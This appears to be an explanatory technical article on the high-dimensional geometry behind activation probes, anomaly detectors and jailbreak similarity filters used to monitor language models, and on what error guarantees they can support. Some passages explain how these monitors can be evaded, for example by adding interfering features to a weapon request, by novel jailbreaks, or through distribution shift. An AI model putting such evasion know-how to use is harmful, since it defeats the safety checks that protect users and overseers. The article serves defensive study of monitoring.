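# What the Geometry of High-Dimensional Representations Lets Probes and Monitors Guarantee

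## Activations, probes, detectors and kinds of guarantee

An activation monitor is a classifier whose input is the internal state of a neural network, rather than the text that goes in or comes out. Developers of large language models run these monitors alongside the model to detect harmful requests, deception and hijacked agents. The internal state consists of vectors with thousands of coordinates. Unlike in three dimensions, random points in a space this large lie at almost equal distances from one another. Nearly perpendicular directions are also so plentiful that a model can store more features (properties of the input, such as "is in French") than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The guarantees possible for a monitor depend partly on this geometry and partly on ordinary statistics, namely which data its developers used and where they set the alarm threshold.

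A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of d numbers for each token, called an activation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports that d is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B. The larger model has 80 layers, so a 500-token prompt produces 40,000 activations.

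### Comparing vectors

An imaginary model with d = 3 produces the activations x = (2, 1, 2), y = (1, 2, 2) and z = (4, 2, 4). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so x has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, y also has length 3, and z has length 6. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so x·y = 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction), and for x and y it is 8/9, about 0.89. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. Since x − y = (1, −1, 0), the distance between x and y is √2, about 1.41.

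The vector z points in the same direction as x, so their cosine is 1, but z lies 3 units away from x. The nearest neighbour of x is therefore z by cosine and y by distance. The squared distance between x and y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y, where |x| is the length of x, so cosine and distance always give the same neighbours when all the vectors have the same length. Real activations vary in length and spread very unevenly over directions (anisotropy), so the choice of measure can change a monitor's output.

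### Three monitors

A **linear probe** computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, which is the dot product with a fixed vector w, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. With w = (1, −1, 0), the activations x, y and z score 1, −1 and 2, so with a threshold of 0 the probe raises an alarm for x and z. The points that score 0 form a plane, or in d dimensions a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions. Whether the probe raises an alarm depends only on which side of this surface the activation lies.

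To find w, developers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and usually fit a logistic regression, which chooses the weights that make the labels most probable. The resulting w, called the probe vector, may differ from the feature's representation vector, which is the direction the feature adds to the activation when present.

A probe gives each token in a text a score, and the developer has to combine these scores. McKenzie and colleagues compared the mean, the maximum, the last token's score and several weighted averages. Their best probe on development data used a second learned vector to weight each token's score, so it was no longer strictly linear, although it still consisted of dot products with activations.

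An **anomaly detector** requires no examples of what it should detect. Developers fit it on normal data alone, typically by computing the mean activation and some measure of spread, and it raises an alarm when a new activation lies too far from the mean. If the normal mean is y and the threshold is 2, then x passes at a distance of 1.41 and z sets off the alarm at 3.61. A harmless novelty that displaces the activation by 3.61 sets off the same alarm as an attack that displaces it equally far. Mahato and Ren (2026) note in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that an unusual image from a robot's camera may be harmless, and a familiar one may come just before a failure. They also cite FAIL-Detect, a robot monitor that its developers trained without any failures. This approach is useful where failures are rare or nobody has seen one yet.

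A **similarity filter** compares an input with stored examples, such as known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A network first turns the input text into one vector, its embedding. The network has usually learned to place texts with similar meanings close together. The filter then computes the cosine between the new embedding and every stored one, and raises an alarm if the highest cosine exceeds a threshold. With x as the only stored example and a threshold of 0.95, z sets off the alarm and y does not. The filter needs no fitting beyond choosing the examples and the threshold, so developers can add a new attack as soon as they learn of it.

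### Why developers use probes

The main reason to use probes is that they add very little computation. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, and a dot product with one of them takes about two operations per coordinate. For the probes that McKenzie and colleagues fitted on Llama-3.3-70B, this comes to about 16,000 operations per token. Running Llama-3.1-8B as a separate monitor takes about 16 billion, a million times as many, yet the probes ranked inputs about as well as monitors of that size on average across the test sets. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also compared probes with separate classifiers, using Anthropic's Claude models, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%. A linear probe adds almost nothing to that cost, and it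 performed as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. However, nobody in that study attacked the probes directly, and the red-teaming prompts in the test data came from people who were attacking other classifiers.

Probes that take little compute also work as a first stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds roughly 1% to compute, while its predecessor added 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026) builds the stages into the probe itself, adding higher-order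 terms to the weighted sum only when the earlier terms leave the case unclear. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes use more than 10,000 times less compute than a language-model monitor.

### Ranking and alarms

Suppose a monitor scores two harmful inputs 9 and 6, and four harmless ones 7, 3, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 5, it flags both harmful inputs and one harmless one. Its recall, the share of positive cases it flags, is 100%, and its false positive rate, the share of negative cases it flags, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false alarm but halves the recall.

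AUROC summarizes the ranking without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The example has eight such pairs, and only the pair 6 and 7 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and negative examples, so the few highest-scoring negatives have little effect on it, even though they determine how many false alarms an operator gets. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations (the best language-model monitor found 55%). McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe should not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that it can serve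 as a first filter, where a false alarm only leads to a second check.

The gap is wider in a robot study by Mahato and Ren, who attached linear probes to OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model attempted five simulated manipulation tasks, and covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 episodes. In the failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe identified the last 15 steps before failure with an AUROC of 0.972. With an alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with undistorted images, the probe raised 3.32 alarms per episode on those same runs.

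Much of this follows from arithmetic. Five per cent of clean scores exceed a threshold set at their 95th percentile, whatever the AUROC. An alarm required two consecutive crossings and then lasted three steps. Alarms covered 2.63% of all clean steps, which implies episodes of roughly 380 steps and, at 5%, about 19 crossings per episode. The AUROC was calculated by comparing steps from failed episodes and included no clean episodes.

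Some of those alarms may have been justified, since 43 of 100 clean episodes failed in the baseline run. In other respects, the figures probably overstate the probe's performance. Fitting and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and the threshold was set on the same runs used to count alarms. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted, a distortion absent from the fitting data, instead of partly covered.

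The same accumulation of readings affects language-model agents, which may take many steps on one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if a monitor wrongly fires on 5% of readings, a harmless task with ten independent readings has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of at least one false alarm. If the readings are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Because a single spurious token could stop a whole reply in Anthropic's production system, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens. Gao also tested a monitor for detecting when agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC over individual runs was 0.922, but at a threshold set beforehand to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the attack had succeeded at least once.

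When attacks are rarer, a detector produces more false alerts for each true one, but its AUROC does not change. In an example from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produces 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* set the threshold to target a recall of 80%. With that recall, a false positive rate of 20% would produce exactly this ratio. If 20 of 1,000 cases are attacks, the detector finds 16 of them and also flags 196 of the 980 harmless cases.

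### Kinds of guarantee

Statements about how often a monitor errs differ in which quantities are fixed and which are random. For example, suppose a toy monitor detects one feature, "asks how to make a weapon". When the feature is present, it adds 1 to the probe's score, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. Other features on the same input also affect the score, because their directions are not exactly perpendicular to the probe vector. Each one's contribution, called interference, is either +0.1 or −0.1 and is always the same for a given feature. If ten other features are active on every input, the monitor errs only when at least eight of them shift the score in the wrong direction, since the total interference is then at least 0.6.

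An **average-case guarantee** bounds the error rate over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, such as last month's traffic. If eight features with the same sign seldom occur together in that traffic, a monitor may err on 0.1% of it but on 20% of inputs from users whose favourite topics share a sign.

With a **high-probability guarantee**, the input is fixed and the model is random. Suppose training sets the ten signs like independent, fair coin flips. The monitor errs on the given input if eight or more signs are wrong, which happens in 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes, a probability of 5.5%. This calculation uses no traffic data, but it depends on the coin-flip assumption. Once the model is trained, its signs are fixed, so the monitor is either always right or always wrong on that input.

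A **uniform guarantee** holds for every input in a stated set, including the worst case. The toy monitor has no such guarantee for inputs with ten other active features if the model stores at least eight features with minus signs. Someone who wants weapon instructions can lower the score to 0.4 or less by working the topics of eight such features into the request. The monitor does have a uniform guarantee for the much smaller set of inputs with at most four other active features, because interference cannot exceed 0.4 and the monitor is therefore right on all of them.

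A held-out test score can support only an average-case guarantee over the distribution that the test cases came from. Even a perfect score on a million ordinary prompts would not rule out a prompt that combines eight minus signs. To rule that out, we would have to know the directions themselves or assume something about them.

The average-case claim also requires enough test cases, and Gao works out how many for false alarms. If the threshold is set at the highest score among n independent harmless cases, the probability that more than 5% of harmless traffic scores above it is at most 0.95ⁿ, because all n cases would have to fall in the lower 95% of scores. This probability drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 cases are enough to limit false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence. A limit of 1% takes 299 cases, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Ten attempts at one task count as a single case because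 they are not independent. The 95% confidence accounts for chance in drawing the test sample and is not a high-probability guarantee for a particular input.

The certificate also does not hold for traffic that differs from the calibration data. For another of the hijacking monitors, Gao used 100 independent harmless cases to certify a threshold with a false-alarm limit of 10%. The false-alarm rate on the test set was 18.7%. An excess this large would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

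## Concentration of measure

Gao's certificates come from counting test cases and don't depend on the number of dimensions. Geometry matters because of a different fact, called concentration of measure. A function that depends on many independent random coordinates, and is not too sensitive to changes in them, takes nearly the same value almost every time. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin 4,096 times and scores heads as +1 and tails as −1, the total can lie anywhere from −4,096 to 4,096, but its standard deviation is only √4,096 = 64. The average score per toss is therefore almost always within 0.05 of zero.

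### The inequality

A standard Gaussian vector g consists of d independent random numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The Lipschitz condition limits how sensitive a function may be. A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for all points x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|,

so moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the output by at most L. For any such function, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove that

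P(|f(g) − E f(g)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)) for every t ≥ 0,

where P stands for probability and E for the mean. With L = 1, the function deviates from its mean by 3 or more with a probability of at most 2.2%, and by 5 or more with a probability of at most 7.5 in a million. The dimension d does not appear on the right-hand side. Since g itself gets longer as d grows, a deviation of 3 becomes small compared with the other distances in the space.

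Several quantities that monitors compute are Lipschitz. The length of a vector, its distance from a fixed point and its distance from the nearest of a set of stored points are all 1-Lipschitz. The score w·x of a linear probe is Lipschitz with L = |w|. Squared length is not Lipschitz, because its rate of change grows without limit away from the origin. The alarm is not Lipschitz either, because it jumps from off to on at the threshold.

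The proof starts by shifting f so that f(g) has mean 0. Let M(λ) denote the mean of exp(λf(g)). Its derivative M′(λ) is the covariance of f(g) and exp(λf(g)), and for Gaussian vectors a formula expresses such a covariance through the gradients of the two functions. The gradient of f has length at most L, so M′(λ) ≤ λL²M(λ) for positive λ. Since M(0) = 1, this implies M(λ) ≤ exp(λ²L²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity is at least c is at most its mean divided by c. Applying this to exp(λf(g)) with c = exp(λt) bounds the probability that f(g) ≥ t by exp(λ²L²/2 − λt). This bound is smallest at λ = t/L², where it equals exp(−t²/(2L²)). The same argument for −f accounts for the factor of 2.

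The coordinates need not be Gaussian. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) describes Paul Lévy's similar bound for points spread uniformly over a sphere. Michel Talagrand proved one for independent, bounded coordinates when f is also convex. In every version, the input is random. A linear probe's score concentrates, yet it grows without limit as the input moves along w. The inequality can therefore support an average-case or high-probability guarantee, but not one that holds for every input. An attacker can search for the rare inputs, and how close these lie to ordinary inputs is a question of isoperimetry.

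### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

The cosine between two independent, uniformly random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Because no direction is special, we can rotate the space so that the second direction lies along the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the unit vector for the first direction. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same mean, so each has mean 1/d. Since the cosine has mean 0, its variance is 1/d.

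The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d. In three dimensions, this is 0.58, and the angle varies widely. For the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, with d = 4,096, it is 1/64, or 0.0156, so the angle is typically within about a degree of 90°. For Llama-3.3-70B, with d = 8,192, it is 0.011.

A d-dimensional space can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more if we allow small cosines between them. To see how many, we can choose each direction with d fair coin flips, setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d. The cosine between two of these directions is then a sum of d independent terms, each +1/d or −1/d with equal probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, if independent terms have mean 0 and the i-th has absolute value at most aᵢ, their sum has absolute value at least t with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(2Σaᵢ²)).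 Here Σaᵢ² = d × 1/d² = 1/d, so the cosine has absolute value at least ε with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2).

A set of m directions has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one pair fails is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs, so it is at most m(m − 1) exp(−dε²/2). This is below 1 whenever m ≤ exp(dε²/4). For any such m, there is a positive probability that no pair fails when the directions are chosen at random, so a set of m directions with no failing pair must exist.

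| Largest cosine tolerated | Directions guaranteed at d = 4,096 | Directions guaranteed at d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 167 |
| 0.10 | 28,000 | 780 million |
| 0.15 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |
| 0.20 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10³⁵ |

Doubling the dimension squares the number of directions the argument guarantees. Even a number that grows exponentially can be small, and the first row gives only 12 directions, far fewer than the 4,096 coordinate axes, which are exactly perpendicular. At d = 4,096, the argument improves on the axes only for tolerances above about 0.09. More directions may well fit at smaller tolerances, but this proof does not show that they do.

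A somewhat smaller set of random directions is usually nearly orthogonal too. Gorban and Tyukin's bound implies that about 2,800 uniformly random directions at d = 4,096 all have pairwise cosines below 0.1 with a probability above 99%. Whether a probe can read that many features depends on interference.

### A cosine of 0.1 between two concepts

The cosine between two independent, uniformly random directions in d = 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d ≈ 0.016. Suppose a researcher extracts directions for "deception" and "refusal" from a model of that width and reports a cosine of 0.1. That is about 6.4 standard deviations from zero, so the 84° angle between the directions doesn't show that the two concepts are unrelated.

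For two directions chosen uniformly and independently, a cosine of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. By the bound above, the probability of a cosine at least that large, positive or negative, is below 3 in a billion. Searching many pairs weakens the evidence against randomness only a little. Among the 499,500 pairs formed by 1,000 random directions, the largest cosine would be around 0.075.

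The overlap is still small. If we split the first direction, which has length 1, into a part along the second direction and a part perpendicular to it, the part along the second has length 0.1. Its squared length is 0.01, so the second direction accounts for 1% of the first one's squared length, and the perpendicular part accounts for the other 99%. At d = 4,096, an overlap this small can still be highly statistically significant.

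The figure of 6.4 also assumes uniform randomness. Real activations are spread unevenly over directions, which can make chance cosines much larger than 1/√d. A cosine of 0.1 may therefore reflect a general property of the model's activations rather than a specific relationship between deception and refusal.

If a probe vector is exactly orthogonal to another feature's representation vector, adding that feature to an activation leaves the probe's score unchanged, whatever else the activation contains. If the cosine between the two vectors is small but not zero, the score changes by the cosine times the strength of the added feature (taking the probe vector to have length 1). With a cosine of 0.1, a feature of strength 1 shifts the score by 0.1, and one of strength 10 shifts it by 1. The angle alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the interference is negligible.

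Features encoded along orthogonal directions can still be statistically dependent. A model might encode "is in French" and "mentions Paris" along orthogonal directions, but if every French text in a sample mentions Paris and no other text does, probes for the two features will score high on exactly the same texts. Orthogonality also does not prevent later layers from combining the two features to produce a single behaviour.

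A cosine near zero is also weak evidence that training has separated two concepts. At d = 4,096, about two-thirds of random pairs of directions have a cosine between −0.0156 and 0.0156, so a reported value of 0.01 does not by itself need an explanation.

### Lengths and distances

The length of a standard Gaussian vector also concentrates. Each squared coordinate has mean 1, so the squared length has mean d. The length is a 1-Lipschitz function of the Gaussian vector, so its variance is at most 1. Since the variance equals the mean squared length minus the square of the mean length, the mean length lies between √(d − 1) and √d. At d = 4,096, these bounds are 63.99 and 64. By the concentration inequality, the length is within 4 of its mean with probability above 99.9%, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between radii of about 60 and 68. In three dimensions, by contrast, the mean length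 is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.67.

Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian rarely fall near the origin, even though the density is highest there, because that region has hardly any volume. Multiplying the radius of a d-dimensional ball by 1 − ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d. In 4,096 dimensions, removing the outer 0.1% of a ball's radius leaves only 1.7% of its volume. Bandeira and colleagues compare this to peeling a high-dimensional orange, where even a very thin peel removes almost all of the fruit.

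The squared distance between two independent samples x and y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. The first two terms are each close to d, and the last is comparatively small because x and y are nearly perpendicular. The distance is therefore about √(2d), or 90.5 at d = 4,096. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) describes the resulting geometry, in which all points lie about equally far from the origin, at nearly right angles to one another, and about √2 times as far from each other as from the origin.

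Concentration of distances is a problem for any method that looks for the nearest stored point. Suppose a query and a million stored points are independent standard Gaussian vectors with d = 4,096. The difference between the query and a stored point is √2 times a standard Gaussian vector, so the concentration inequality applies to each distance with L = √2. A union bound over the million distances shows that, with 99% probability, all of them lie between 81.8 and 99.3. The farthest point is therefore at most 21% farther away than the nearest.

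The effect appears well below 4,096 dimensions. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) simulated a million points with independent, uniformly distributed coordinates and measured their distances from 1,000 query points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. At 10 dimensions, this ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and at 20 the farthest point was only four times as far away as the nearest.

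Beyer and colleagues also prove a general theorem about the distance between a random query and a random data point, divided by its mean. If the variance of this ratio tends to 0 as d grows, then for a fixed number of data points and any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far from the query as the nearest tends to 1. This is because the ratio converges to 1 for every data point, so the smallest and largest ratios do too. The theorem also covers powers of the distance. Independent coordinates meet the condition because the squared distance is then a sum of d terms whose mean grows like d and whose standard deviation grows only like √d.

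*On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) defines relative contrast as the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest. For independent coordinates, relative contrast falls like 1/√d, so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves it. With Euclidean distance, this is because the gap stays roughly constant while the distances grow like √d.

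They recommend Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, over Euclidean distance. In their simulations with ten random points in 100 dimensions, Manhattan distance had the higher relative contrast in 98.2% of trials. On all five labelled datasets they tested, more of the neighbours found using Manhattan distance were of the correct class. Manhattan distance improves relative contrast only by a constant factor, and the contrast still falls like 1/√d.

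Gorban and Tyukin describe concentration as both a curse and a blessing. Distances between random points in high dimensions are nearly equal, which makes similarity search difficult but also makes the geometry of random data simple. This near-equality also underlies their stochastic separation theorems, which concern how easily a linear classifier can separate one random point from many others.

### When the premises fail

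All these calculations assume many coordinates that vary more or less independently, which may not be true of real data. Gorban and colleagues repeat a warning from the mathematician Věra Kůrková that many attractive concentration results are about independent samples from very simple distributions, and real datasets are not such samples.

The clearest exception is data with many coordinates but few degrees of freedom. Beyer and colleagues generated points on a plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions. The ratio of farthest to nearest distance behaved as it does in one or two dimensions, however many coordinates they added. If each point's coordinates are all equal, the data lie on a line, and the nearest neighbour is as meaningful as it is for single numbers.

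Contrast can fall even when all coordinates are correlated. In another simulation from the same paper, each coordinate was a new random number plus half the previous coordinate, so all coordinates were correlated, and the variance increased from one coordinate to the next. The contrast fell almost exactly as it did for independent uniform coordinates. Whether contrast is preserved depends on whether each additional coordinate adds enough variation of its own.

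A theorem about the limit of large d can be a poor guide to a particular d, as an example between these extremes shows. Suppose the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, but the i-th has variance 1/i. Beyer and colleagues note that their theorem still applies, so contrast eventually vanishes. But the mean squared distance grows only like the logarithm of d. At d = 4,096, the standard deviation of the squared distance is still about 20% of its mean, compared with 2.2% for coordinates of equal variance. With equal variances, the ratio would be 20% at a dimension of about 48, which is called the effective dimension of the data.

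*CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) proves that classical outlier scores based on distance or local density also become nearly equal as the dimension grows, but more slowly when the data have high kurtosis, meaning that extreme values are more common. On such data, a detector's scores can therefore still differ somewhat at a dimension where they would be nearly equal on Gaussian data.

Nearest neighbours also remain meaningful when the right answer is very close to the query. An exact copy of a stored example lies at distance 0 in any number of dimensions. For vectors of length 1, unrelated random directions are about 1.41 apart, whereas two embeddings with a cosine of 0.95 are only 0.32 apart. Nearest neighbours are therefore meaningful for a filter that looks for close variants of known jailbreaks, if the embedding network places those variants close together. Beyer and colleagues point out that staying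 within a fixed distance gets harder as dimensions increase, because every coordinate adds to the total difference.

Clusters are the other favourable case, but only if they are far enough apart. Suppose two standard Gaussian clusters in 4,096 dimensions have centres 10 units apart. Points in the same cluster are about 90.5 apart, and points in different clusters about 91.1. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of a single distance, which is about 1. If the centres are instead 90.5 units apart, points in different clusters are about 128 apart, and the two groups of distances are easy to distinguish.

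Even then, a nearest-neighbour search can identify the cluster but not a meaningful best match inside it, because the distances within the cluster are nearly equal. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the search should return the whole cluster. The query must also fall inside one of the clusters. If it falls elsewhere, as a new kind of attack might, the clusters can all be about equally far away, and the nearest one is then barely more informative than the others.

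Real data can fall between these cases. Beyer and colleagues tested about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers derived from its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance of the nearest neighbour. For the other 85%, fewer than half did. This is far more contrast than independent coordinates would give in 64 dimensions, but much less than people would expect from two or three dimensions. Beyer and colleagues recommend measuring the distances between random queries and random data points before relying on a nearest-neighbour method. If the nearest distance is not much smaller than the average, the nearest neighbour may not be a useful match.

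## Linear separability and what a good fit shows

Hyperplanes are easy to fit in high dimensions. A linear probe has one adjustable weight for each of the d coordinates. When there are fewer examples than weights, the probe can usually reproduce any labels, even meaningless ones, so a perfect score on the fitting data is no evidence that the model encodes the feature.

### Cover's counting theorem

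In the plane, a straight line can separate four points according to 14 of their 16 possible labellings, provided no three of the points lie on one line. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that pair opposite corners. Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For n points in d dimensions and a probe whose threshold is 0, the number of labellings the probe can fit exactly is

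N(n, d) = 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The points must be in general position, which here means that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. An adjustable threshold acts like one extra coordinate, so the four points in the plane give N(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

The proof adds the points one at a time. Any labelling of the first n points that a probe can fit extends to the next point in at least one way, since the new point falls on one side of the hyperplane or the other. It extends in both ways exactly when some hyperplane that fits the old labels also passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so N(n, d − 1) labellings extend in both ways. Therefore N(n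 + 1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d − 1), and the formula follows from N(1, d) = 2.

Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the share of all labellings that a probe can fit. This share equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. At d = 4,096, a probe can therefore fit every labelling of up to 4,096 points, and exactly half of all labellings of 8,192. The share falls sharply around 8,192 points, from about 98% at 8,000 to about 1% at 8,400.

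The count does not depend on how the points are spread, so the theorem also covers very unevenly spread activations. Two activations that differ only in the sixth decimal place count as much as two that lie far apart, although a probe may need very large weights to separate the close pair.

### Separability in trained models

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often linear classifiers fit real activations exactly. They used six datasets of labelled texts, such as true and false statements about cities, and the 28 layers of one language model. For each of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer, they trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the hyperplane with the widest margin between two classes. It reached zero training error in 152 cases. The rate was lowest for CounterFact, a set of factual claims, at 22 of 28 layers. The perceptron, a simpler algorithm,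 reached zero error in 144 cases. Because a fair number of runs ended with convergence warnings, Gao and colleagues call the result a diagnostic signal rather than a certificate.

How much this result means depends on the number of training examples, which the paper does not give. Training used 60% of the data, which for one dataset, Cities, was probably about 900 statements. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), which Gao and colleagues cite for Cities, used 1,496 of its statements, and most of the Cities accuracies in *RAPTOR* fit that total. If a fifth of the statements, rounded up, were used for testing, each split would have 300 test statements, and an accuracy averaged over the five random splits would be a multiple of 1/1,500. For four of the five probing methods compared, each model's accuracy at the chosen layer matches such a multiple. The paper doesn't name the model used for the check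 either, but the two 28-layer models in the study, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, have d = 3,072 and d = 3,584.

If these figures are right, a probe could have fitted any labels on the Cities training set, so separability there is no evidence that the model represents truth. The machine failed to separate the classes in two of the 28 layers, although Cover's theorem guarantees that this many points are separable if they are in general position. Either it stopped too early or the activations were not in general position, for example because several statements produced the same activation. Separability would be much more informative with a training set of well over 2d points, because hardly any random labelling of so many points is separable.

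Accuracy on new data differed widely between datasets that were almost equally separable. For Qwen2.5-7B, Gao and colleagues report test accuracies of 99.4% on Cities, 75.2% on HateXplain (hateful posts) and 73.4% on Common (whether a claim is common knowledge), with the layer chosen on validation data. The machine had separated the classes at 26, 26 and 24 of the 28 layers, respectively. An earlier version of the paper gives the HateXplain count for a dataset called HateEval instead, so the HateXplain comparison is less certain than the other two.

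Separable data also leave logistic regression with no best finite set of weights. Once a hyperplane classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all the weights always makes the correct labels more probable under the probe, so the probe's confidence depends on when the software stops. The usual remedy is a penalty on the squared length of w. On Common, again with Qwen2.5-7B, test accuracy was 65.6% with a preset penalty and 73.4% with one tuned on validation data.

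### One point against a very large set

In Cover's theorem, the limit for arbitrary labellings is about 2d points. Monitoring often involves a more lopsided task, in which a probe must separate one or a few known attacks from a large volume of harmless traffic. Here the number of points can be far larger. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, prove that a hyperplane can probably separate a random point from a random set whose size grows exponentially with d.

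Suppose that n points are independent and uniformly distributed in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and call one of them x. For some r between 0 and 1, draw the hyperplane perpendicular to x at distance r from the centre. It separates x from the rest if x lies farther than r from the centre and no other point lies beyond the hyperplane. The probability that x lies within r of the centre is r^d, which is the inner ball's share of the volume. The cap beyond the hyperplane fits inside half a ball of radius ρ = √(1 − r²), so each other point falls in it with probability at most ρ^d/2. By the union bound, the hyperplane separates x from the rest with probability at least

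1 − r^d − (n − 1)ρ^d/2.

With r = 1/√2, both r^d and ρ^d equal 2^(−d/2). At d = 100, a random point is then separable from 20 trillion others with a probability above 99%. For sets of up to 2.7 million points, the probability that every point is separable from all the others is also above 99%.

Gorban and Tyukin also prove a version for independent coordinates between 0 and 1. The permitted number of points again grows exponentially with dimension, but much more slowly. If the coordinates are uniform, the bound at d = 4,096 guarantees separation with 99% probability for only about 5,000 points. They describe these estimates as far from optimal, and in their simulations with 20,000 points, separation was often much more common than the bound implies. Both versions assume the points are drawn at random from a well-behaved distribution, which may not be true of real activations.

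Gorban and Tyukin proposed the theorems as a way to repair AI systems. When a deployed system makes a mistake on an input, its operator can add a linear unit that detects that input and overrides the answer. The unit needs no iterative training, because its weights are the input's vector minus the mean of the data. Nearly all other inputs fall on the opposite side of the hyperplane, so the system handles them as before. Two linear units in sequence are even less likely to fail. With 2.74 million points at d = 100, the bound on their probability of failure for a given point is below 5 in 10¹⁴.

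The same theorems show that catching known cases is limited evidence that a monitor will catch new ones. Suppose that ten "attacks" and a million "harmless" inputs are all independent standard Gaussian vectors with d = 4,096, so the attacks have nothing in common. The probe vector is the sum of the ten attack vectors, and the threshold is 2,048. Each attack scores about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 210, because its dot product with itself is about 4,096 and its dot products with the other nine are small. The harmless inputs score about 0, with a standard deviation of about 202, so the threshold is ten standard deviations above their mean. The probe almost certainly flags all ten attacks and none of the million harmless inputs. But an eleventh attack drawn in the same way has the same distribution of scores as a harmless input, so the probe almost certainly misses it.

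If a filter stops ten known jailbreaks with no false alarms in a million logged prompts, that is therefore very weak evidence that it will stop the next one. Gorban and Tyukin write that for data with 100 attributes and fewer than 2.7 million samples, "we should not be surprised" to find every sample separable from the rest. How easy separation is depends on the effective dimension, however. If it were 48, as in the earlier example with unequal variances, summing ten random vectors would no longer work, because the interference among the attacks would be about as large as the gap to the threshold.

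### Accuracy on new data

High dimension does not help a probe predict random labels on examples it was not fitted on. If a coin toss decides every label, the test labels are independent of the probe, so each prediction is right with probability one half, regardless of the dimension d or how well the probe fits its training data. On 1,000 test examples, the accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points around 50%. An accuracy of 90% on such a test set therefore requires a real relation between activations and labels.

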